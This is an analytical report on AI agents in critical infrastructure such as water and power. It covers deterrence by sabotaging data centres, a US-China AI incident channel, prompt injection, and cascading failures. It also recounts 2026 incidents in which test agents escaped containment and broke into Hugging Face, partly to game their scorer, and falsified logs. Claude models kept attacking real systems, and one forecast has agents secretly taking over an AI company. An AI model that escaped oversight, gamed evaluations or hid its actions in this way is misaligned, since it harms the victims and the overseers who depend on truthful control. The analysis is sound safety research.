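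Iran's statement about Bahrain doesn't settle whether that strike was lawful. The site might have been a military objective if the US military was using it and disabling it gave a definite advantage. Even then, Iran would have had to consider the harm to civilians. The public evidence doesn't show what the military kept there.

The protocol gives some infrastructure extra protection. It forbids attacking drinking-water installations in order to deprive civilians of water. Hacking the water utility's pumps for that purpose would break the rule, whereas bombing the data centre that runs the utility's agent would probably raise the question of proportionality instead. Governments must also keep military objectives away from civilians as far as they can. A provider that moves its military customers to separate sites makes its civilian sites harder to justify as targets.

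These rules apply only during an armed conflict and mostly concern attacks that cause harm. They don't forbid a government from keeping dormant access to a rival's power grid in peacetime, though other parts of international law may.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists want governments to threaten each other's data centres to keep the peace. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

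Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a country that is close to building superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The country could lose control of that AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a strong reason to stop the project, and data centres are easy to sabotage. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. A country that expects this has little to gain from racing ahead. The three authors think this already describes relations between the major powers, and that governments should make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on which steps count as escalation and building data centres away from cities.

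One objection, raised by Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a country may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious. Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but they may miss a better training method that needs fewer of both. They might then attack a harmless project or fail to stop a dangerous one.

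Timing makes this worse, because under MAIM a country has to act on a guess before its rival succeeds, whereas under mutual assured destruction it can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate. The sabotage may also achieve little, since developers save copies of the model during training and could continue in a hidden or better-protected data centre. If the damage lasts only weeks, the saboteur has risked a war for a short delay. The threat of sabotage is also hard to believe if carrying it out could lead to a nuclear exchange.

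Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked before with imperfect information, and that a critic has to offer something better. They have a point that rivals will be tempted to sabotage such a project whether or not anyone recommends it. That makes MAIM more convincing as a description of the danger than as a plan for avoiding it. The Gulf strikes are weak evidence for either side, because Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop an AI project.

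MAIM is about sabotaging AI in development. Sabotaging a training run mostly delays the developer, who can restart from a saved copy. An attack on the pump agent's provider would disrupt AI already in service and harm whoever depends on it that day. A government might accept sabotage of a training run as part of a technological rivalry but treat disruption of a service as an attack on its people.

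An attacker may be unable to sabotage a state's AI training without also disrupting services that depend on AI. Providers can train new models and serve old ones in the same data centre, so cutting its power to stop a training run could also disconnect a utility that relies on a model served there. A covert attack that spoils a model's weights could also affect the public if the developer doesn't notice and releases the model. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be safer if governments and providers kept training separate from services that people depend on, but providers save money by switching chips between the two jobs instead of leaving them idle.

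### Fault, attack or misbehaving model

A government has to know what happened before it can decide how to respond. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been teaching them.

When AI controls infrastructure, a government has another possible cause to consider after a failure. If the pumps stop in several towns that use the same agent, the cause may be a fault, a foreign attack, or the model doing something nobody told it to do.

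| Evidence | Fault | Foreign attack | Model's own misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account sent valid commands | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Many towns failed together | Likely after a bad update | Likely if the attacker reached the provider | Possible, since they share a model |
| Someone altered the logs | Unlikely | Common | Possible |
| The agent had read a planted instruction | No | Yes, in a prompt injection | No |

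The third row reflects the incident in which agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, which investigators would normally take as a sign of a human intruder. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Australia is a US ally, but the same agent could have broken into a Chinese government system, and Beijing might have doubted an American explanation that no person had ordered the break-in.

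The danger of mistaking a fault for an attack is greatest when governments already expect an attack. Suppose a fault has a 2% chance of stopping the pumps in any given week. In a quiet week, officials might put the chance of a foreign attack with the same effect at 0.01%. If the pumps stop, they should put the chance that an attack was the cause at only about 0.5% (0.01 ÷ 2.01). In a crisis, fear might lead them to raise their estimate of the weekly chance of an attack to 2%, and the same stoppage would then look as likely to be an attack as a fault. If the true weekly chance were 0.2%, the probability that an attack stopped the pumps would be about 9% (0.2 ÷ 2.2).

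The November 2026 ground stop could have been misread this way, because it came in a year when attackers had already struck dozens of water systems. The FAA and its contractor traced the problem to a router. Investigating an AI agent could take longer, because the team would need to find out what the agent had read and whether anyone had altered its weights.

Governments can reduce the risk by finding out what caused an outage before they retaliate. They have more time to do this if, for example, a water utility can switch to manual operation, but they lose that time if they have linked their own AI systems to automatic retaliation. After the leaders of the United States and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military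 actions by itself. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported his remarks, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. A verbal understanding like this leaves open what counts as a major action and what a person has to do to be "involved".

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments had announced a way to warn each other about AI incidents two months earlier, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House said on 25 September 2026 that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for this purpose and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China confirmed both the next day, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's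 preferred term for AI.

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said they had held a first session during trade talks in September and would hold another before the end of November (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

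A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of early December, no public report appears to show that the channel is in operation. Defence officials from both countries also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but a memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

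The governments also have to decide when to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor intrusions, which both sides might stop reading carefully, while a high one might delay the first warning until after the damage.

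A warning works best when the sender has lost control of an agent and wants to be believed. The sender can then identify the computers the agent is using and help the other side block them. But a government that ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. The receiver would therefore need evidence, but the sender might not want to share details of its most advanced models with its main rival. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, and the channel suits accidents much better.

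The sender also has to know there is something to report. Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to tell their own governments about serious incidents. Even a company that wants to report quickly may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026, but the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the US government would have had no explanation to send for the first week.

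## Ordinary cybersecurity or a separate route to catastrophe

If a compromised AI agent stopped the pumps in twenty towns, security engineers would try to shut the attacker out, restore the systems and warn other utilities, as they do after any break-in. Some writers on catastrophic risk think that wide use of AI could make this kind of recovery impossible. If they are right, compromised AI is a different problem from the hacking that companies already deal with.

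### An IT system like any other

In May 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners in Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US write that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems", because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks. The agencies want organisations to secure AI within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, using familiar measures such as access management, monitoring and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises companies that deploy agents to draw on established security controls.

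Past attacks on infrastructure support this position, because the damage was local or repairable. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored power within six hours. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, but Maersk, one of the victims, restored its global applications in 13 days. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a network of AI bots could cause billions of dollars in damage, according to Gulf News, but NotPetya had already caused that much without AI.

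But a short history can't rule out a rare disaster. If the chance of a catastrophic attack had been 17% in each of the sixteen years since the discovery of Stuxnet, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. Few people think the risk was near that high, but their confidence comes more from knowing how power grids and plants work than from sixteen years without a catastrophe. For most of that time, utilities also had no AI agents to depend on.

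The agencies write that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and that gaps in current testing make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. They also warn that failures often come from how components interact, so checking each one separately is not enough.

They therefore recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. For the water utility, an engineer would start with the outcome to prevent, a town without water, and then map who or what can command each pump and what information they act on. The engineer would then ask when each command would be dangerous, for example if it came too late, lasted too long or never came. The same analysis applies whether the cause is a hacker, a software bug or a badly behaved model, so the "existing frameworks" can cover more than firewalls and passwords.

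### Unfit for critical work

The AI Now Institute, which published the "Friendly Fire" attack on coding agents, wants agents kept out of critical infrastructure because it thinks nobody can fix the way language models mix up data and instructions. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent also meets at least one of these conditions:

- It can run arbitrary code.
- It can reach security-critical systems.
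- Its output goes to an automated process that doesn't clean its input.
- People use its output to make decisions about security or safety.

The last condition covers agents that only give advice. If the pump agent reads tickets from outsiders and its plan affects how much water is left to fight a fire, the institute would presumably reject it even if an operator started every pump by hand.

The institute's claim is that agents are unfit for use in critical systems. That could be true even if the worst result were one town losing its water supply. The institute mentions "potentially existential risks to critical systems", but it doesn't explain how the harm would spread across a society or become permanent.

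A catastrophe could also happen without the flaw the institute describes, because a model that perfectly separated data from instructions could still have a backdoor, and its provider could still fail.

The government agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, so for now they would keep agents away from the pumps, as would the institute. But the agencies also advise organisations to widen an agent's access in stages as they learn its limits, while the institute doubts that agents will ever be suitable for this work.

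### Losing the chance to recover

Paul Christiano described how recovery could become impossible in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). His account, somewhat simplified, has five steps:

1. Training rewards AI systems that perform well. A system that wants influence for itself may also perform well, because that is a good way to gain influence.
2. Such systems make themselves useful, and people come to depend on them.
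3. Some AI systems fail, but protecting against a large failure is expensive. If people fix the small failures quickly, they may never get a medium-sized one that convinces them to pay.
4. Eventually society could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well.
5. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. This puts others in situations unlike those they trained on, so they fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes.

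Christiano was writing about what happens if developers fail to align AI. In his view, this differs from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them. An aligned pump agent would not pose this problem unless an attacker had altered its weights and kept control of them. Otherwise, the agent would help refill the tanks once the utility had shut out the attacker.

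But the cascade in the fifth step doesn't require bad goals. Suppose each failed system causes *R* others to fail on average. If *R* is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average total of two, including the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). If *R* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *R* is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until no systems are left to fail. A society that links its systems more closely might therefore notice little change until *R* gets close to 1. Nobody has measured *R* for infrastructure run by AI.

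In his 2021 interview for AXRP, Christiano said people might be unable to stop relying on an AI workforce because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems could prevent them from stopping. The first reason applies even if every system is aligned. But he was imagining 100 billion AI workers, whereas plant operators today describe AI that mostly gives advice.

### Text that becomes a command

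If compromised AI is a separate route to catastrophe, it should have some dangerous property that older software lacks. One candidate is the lack of a boundary between data and commands, but David C points out that many older security holes also come from confusing the two. In cross-site scripting, for example, text that an attacker submits to a website runs as code in another visitor's browser. In a buffer overflow, input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory and can change what the program does.

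Engineers can fix the underlying cause of these older vulnerabilities, but language models have no equivalent fix. Databases have parameterised queries, and some processors now label areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation.

A flaw can remain a threat for years after a complete fix is available. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. If an attacker got certain text into a log, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. The developers soon removed the dangerous feature, but the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated in 2022, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Many plants have a more basic weakness, because their PLCs carry out valid commands without checking who sent them.

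An operator can also limit the damage without fixing the model. One rule, which David C relays from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's ticket at a water utility could then do only what the stranger may do, so it could not operate the pumps. This is ordinary access control, but it works only if the utility knows who wrote each ticket.

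### One flaw in many sectors

Older software can also fail in many sectors at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 disrupted airlines, hospitals and financial companies without any AI, and nearly every industry used Log4j.

Yet seven months after the Log4j flaw was disclosed, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw. One likely reason is that attackers who break into a thousand organisations still don't know how a thousand different plants work. Stuxnet's makers knew the plant at Natanz in detail, but their worm could not have sabotaged a waterworks. NotPetya spread through dozens of countries but could do little except wreck computers.

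### Competence that comes with the access

A hijacked AI agent could combine the reach of NotPetya with the detailed knowledge of the target that went into Stuxnet. If twenty utilities use the same model to run their pumps, each copy already has information about its own plant, so an attacker who controlled the model would not have to study the plants one by one. The agent could also correct mistakes during the attack, such as the wrong relay addresses in the 2016 Kyiv malware.

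HSToday describes a compromised agent in a hospital as "a corrupted decision-maker" rather than a traditional malware incident. The closest precedent is a human insider. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed a sewage control system in Queensland, Australia, used his knowledge of it to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. But he knew only one system, and someone who wanted insiders at twenty utilities would have to recruit twenty people, any of whom might refuse or talk.

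This is the most important proposed difference, though it matters less if an aligned model refuses the attacker's instructions or the plant's physical barriers hold.

Some experts think fears about AI-driven attacks are exaggerated. In a Gulf News article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI going rogue. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers an AI takeover of the internet unlikely anytime soon because today's best models need massive data centres, and few places could host them. That limit is a good reason to doubt that a runaway model could copy itself everywhere, but it's less reassuring about a compromised provider, which already has the data centres and connections to its customers.

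### Faster than people can respond

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in an opinion piece for POWER that AI can discover and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while infrastructure operators take months to discover and recover from an attack. His company supplies the energy industry, so it may benefit from demand for better security. He also compares the time needed to start an attack with the time needed to finish recovering from one. Whether people can respond in time depends on how fast the attack does damage and how fast staff can stop it.

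Software has long been faster than people. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. It also disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for nearly five hours, although the reactor was already shut down and staff had an older backup. The main collapse in that year's blackout in the United States and Canada took about seven minutes. Protective relays act even faster, so a language model that takes several seconds to answer is slow by power-grid standards.

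AI may matter more because it speeds up preparation for an attack. The long preparation for the 2015 attack in Ukraine gave defenders months to find the intruders. Booz Allen's models took 16 minutes to get from the outer network to the control zone of its imitation factory. If real attackers can work that quickly, operators will lose most of the time they had to detect an intrusion.

Simonovich describes the summer's break-ins by AI agents as near-misses. He expects a glut of unsupported software because many companies will secure only current and future versions. Still, he mostly recommends familiar measures, including faster patching, separate network zones, least privilege and backups.

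### What turns an outage into a catastrophe

Control over many power plants can cause a large outage, but the outage becomes a catastrophe only if people can't restore power in time. The National Governors Association (2024) found no common definition of a "prolonged and widespread" outage. It reports that, unlike ordinary major outages, these last several weeks, affect a high percentage of customers over a wide area, and involve severe physical damage.

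In 2018 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of senior executives and officials who advise the US president, concluded that existing national plans and resources would not be enough to handle an outage that lasted weeks or months and affected tens of millions of people.

Past blackouts show why breadth alone is not sufficient.

| Event | Affected | Duration | Main reason for the duration |
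|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada, 2003 | 55 million people | Mostly under two days, up to four in some US areas | Protective equipment had prevented most physical damage |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Crews closed the breakers by hand |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | About 1.5 million customers, nearly the whole island | Up to 11 months | A hurricane had destroyed much of the grid |

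The Puerto Rico outage was by far the longest. A George Washington University study for the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the five months after the hurricane, though the outage did not cause all of them. The mainland was still functioning and could send crews, generators and supplies. An outage as long as Puerto Rico's and as wide as the one in 2003 would leave far fewer places able to help.

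Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines, are among the hardest parts of a grid to replace. According to Utility Dive's summary of the advisory council's 2024 report, the average wait for a transformer was 120 weeks, up from about 50 in 2021, and the largest could take 210 weeks, or about four years. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* gives three to four years for large transformers at substations and generators.

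These are waiting times for normal orders. In an emergency, utilities could use spares, move transformers from less important sites and ask manufacturers to put urgent orders first. But a widespread attack could destroy more transformers than there are spares.

An attacker would first have to destroy large transformers through software, which no publicly known cyberattack has done. But software can wreck heavy electrical equipment. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory ruined a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Doing the same at hundreds of sites would require detailed knowledge of each one, which is why an agent that already has that knowledge is worrying.

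If the equipment survives, staff who can operate it manually can shorten an outage, but widespread AI use may erode that skill. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that people who deploy AI today often have to understand the system well, but that this work may also become automated. A utility's staff could then lose the ability to rebuild the automation as well as to run the pumps without it.

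Repairs also depend on other services, which may have failed for the same reason. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, operators cut power to prevent the grid from collapsing. Some of the cuts hit equipment that supplied natural gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. Repair crews likewise need fuel, telephones and spare parts, and the companies that provide these need electricity.

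AI can create this kind of dependence between companies that otherwise have little to do with each other. If the water utility, the telephone company and the repair contractor all rent the same model, an attacker who compromises its provider could stop the pumps and delay their repair. The utility can check for this in advance by asking its contractors which AI provider they use and whether they could send a crew without it.

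## Whether the danger lies in the model or in its deployment

Suppose staff at a company running a power grid use a language model in a chat window to explain procedures and draft reports. Later the company connects the same model to its control room and lets it open circuit breakers. The model's weights and goals have not changed, but an attacker who takes it over can now cause a blackout instead of only giving bad advice.

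The company could also leave the control room as it is and replace the model. An aligned model would try to keep the power on, while a misaligned one might cut it off to serve a goal of its own.

| | Aligned model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Bad advice if an attacker compromises it | Bad advice even without an attacker |
| Grid control room | Blackout if an attacker compromises it | Blackout even without an attacker |

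Connecting the model to the breakers increases the damage it can do, whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned model could cause the same worst outcome as an aligned one, but without needing an attacker. In this example, the deployment determines how severe the harm could be, while the model's alignment affects how likely it is.

Safety engineers have traditionally studied systems in the settings where they are used. They assess a self-driving car, for example, for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Work on "upstream" safety typically examines the model apart from any particular use, for instance whether it could evade human control.

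Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying the context. Its example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the email never sees the page, so it could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails at all. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the deployment level.

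Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. Their argument is also weaker for an agent in a control room. The connection that makes the agent dangerous also lets it see power flows, breaker positions and work orders, which give it some of the context it needs to recognise a bad instruction.

### A formula for the risk

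For a system with authority to do serious harm, a simple model of the yearly risk is

risk = [1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)] × *s*

Here *m* is the chance that the model is misaligned and attempts something harmful, *c* is the chance that an attacker compromises the system, and *s* is the chance that the safeguards then fail. If the first two events are independent, (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*) is the chance that neither happens, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one does.

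The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves, with *s* set at 10%.

| | *m* = 0.1%, *c* = 2% | *m* = 2%, *c* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per year | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| With perfect alignment (*m* = 0) | 0.20%, a cut of about 5% | 0.01%, a cut of about 95% |
| With perfect security (*c* = 0) | 0.01%, a cut of about 95% | 0.20%, a cut of about 5% |
| With safeguards that fail half as often | 0.10%, a cut of 50% | 0.10%, a cut of 50% |

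Nobody has measured *m* or *c* for a real power grid, so we don't know which column is closer to the truth. Better safeguards help equally in both, so they are a good choice for an operator who knows neither value.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the company's own models in a similar way. It separately estimates how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed, since harm requires both. It leaves out intentional misuse, so it has no equivalent for most of *c*. It does consider poisoned training data, which Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule out. Poisoning could make the model itself misaligned, and would then count towards both *m* and *c*.

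### Why the terms are not independent

Alignment also lowers *c*, because an aligned model refuses some planted instructions. If perfect alignment cut *c* from 2% to 1% in the left-hand column, the risk would fall by 52% instead of 5%. However good the model was, some of *c* would remain, such as the risk from stolen passwords.

A model's capability can raise *s*. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but judged its overall risk to be higher than that of earlier models, though still very low. One reason was that the model's skill at programming and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic compares the model to a mountaineering guide, in a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced guide may put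 clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

Operators likewise give more authority to a model they trust. Suppose the grid company trusts its aligned model enough to stop requiring approval for some commands. In the left-hand column, if *c* stays at 2%, a rise in *s* from 10% to 10.5% is enough to cancel the whole benefit of perfect alignment. If alignment also halves *c*, *s* would have to rise to about 21%. The formula also weights all harm equally, so it leaves out the greater damage an agent with more authority can do.

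### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them on isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than it gives its customers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

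Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment had left the internet connection open. The models got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws.

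Some people conclude that whether a boundary holds depends on the model it contains. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that the company's models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. The agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape an environment that OpenAI says it had tested. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the university's Justin Cappos explains that models pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives the personal view of Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, who found both the agents' motives and their abilities far more worrying than those in earlier public incidents.

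Others blame negligent containment. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid responsibility. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the security of the test environments was "extremely lax". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted by Governance Intelligence, points out that switching off safeguards is a human decision. An article in Lawfare adds that OpenAI's account of models too capable to contain also advertises them.

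OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI was also not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

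After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This is good evidence that deployment affects how dangerous a model is, although OpenAI ran the test itself.

The model mattered too. A weaker one would probably not have found the unknown flaws. Some agents running under the same lax conditions read the message board and declined to take part. One agent had doubts about attacking a real company but went ahead after another posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. One agent's misbehaviour can therefore affect another much as an attacker's planted instruction would, which makes *m* and *c* harder to separate.

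Both explanations can be true, because containment that was adequate for last year's model may be negligent for this year's. The outside investigation cannot show how much each contributed, because METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, not the effectiveness of the safeguards.

Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It saw no evidence that any model pursued its own goal. For most of each run, the models wrongly believed they were in a simulation, much as the pump agent is wrong about its tank when its gauge gives a false reading. The formula doesn't cover this case, since there was no attacker and arguably no misalignment.

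The three Claude models still reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and kept attacking them. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, and each model faced a different scenario.

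### When a system becomes critical

*AGI Ruin* places the first critical try at the point when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, which would probably coincide with the training or release of a new model. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* places it at the first time that AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. One AI might be able to do this alone, but Carlsmith also considers groups of agents that could do it only together, perhaps without coordinating. Such groups become harder to avoid as agents take on crucial economic and military work, because more of the world's power is then exercised through them. He adds that we won't necessarily know when a critical try is happening.

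Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems' motives, but the same build-up of authority matters if an attacker takes them over. Twenty water utilities might adopt the same rented agent one by one over three years, in a region where neighbouring towns can bring in enough water as long as no more than eleven run dry at once. The twelfth contract would create a danger that the first eleven did not, even if every utility ran the same release of the model. The manager who signs it may not know about the other customers. The same danger could arise without a new contract if the utilities dismissed the staff who could run the pumps by hand.

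Testing a model before its release would miss this change, because the danger depends on decisions that operators make later. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would miss it too. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise such thresholds as arbitrary. To notice the change, a regulator would have to track how much equipment each model controls and review a deployment again when an operator gives an agent new permissions.

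Gradual adoption gives operators some of the retries that Yudkowsky thinks AI developers will lack, because early failures happen while neighbours can still help. Operators can also take authority back from the agents, as long as people can still do the work. But operators would learn little from eleven separate local failures about what happens when a provider fails and every town loses its agent at once.

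Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complex things right on the first try, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. The utilities could do this by switching off their agents together for a day, with water tankers standing by. A drill at a single utility would not show whether there are enough tankers and repair crews for all twenty.

### A model that is critical wherever it runs

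The argument so far assumes that an AI system has only the authority its operator gives it, which is not always true. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay on test machines, but they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and broke into Hugging Face's servers. A capable enough model might take whatever authority it lacked, and then it would matter much less whether an operator had deployed it in a chat window or a control room. Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that advanced agents are a substantial threat even in environments without sensitive information.

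Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News about one way this could happen. A model could arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, where its developer could no longer switch it off. John Thickstun's objection that few data centres could host such a model applies here.

It applies less to the route that worries Cotra, because an AI company already has the hardware. In August 2026 she thought it likely that within six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company. Later models might then join the operation, until the agents controlled the company and the development of its next models. This is one investigator's forecast, and the agents she had studied were not trying very hard to hide from people.

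The July incident supports a more limited conclusion. The agents could run code and reach a server with internet access, so they were not limited to a chat window. The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later test suggests that deployment still makes a large difference for models at this level. But an operator can no longer assume that an agent can do only what its permissions allow, and has to consider what else the agent could reach by using them.

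If a future model could overcome any safeguard, *s* would be close to 1 wherever the model ran, and the risk would be roughly *m* + *c*. Alignment would then be indispensable, because no deployment of a misaligned model would be safe. Security would be just as necessary, because someone who stole the weights or planted a secret loyalty could use the model's abilities without waiting for an operator to connect it to a power grid. The developer would therefore have to protect the model from the start of training.
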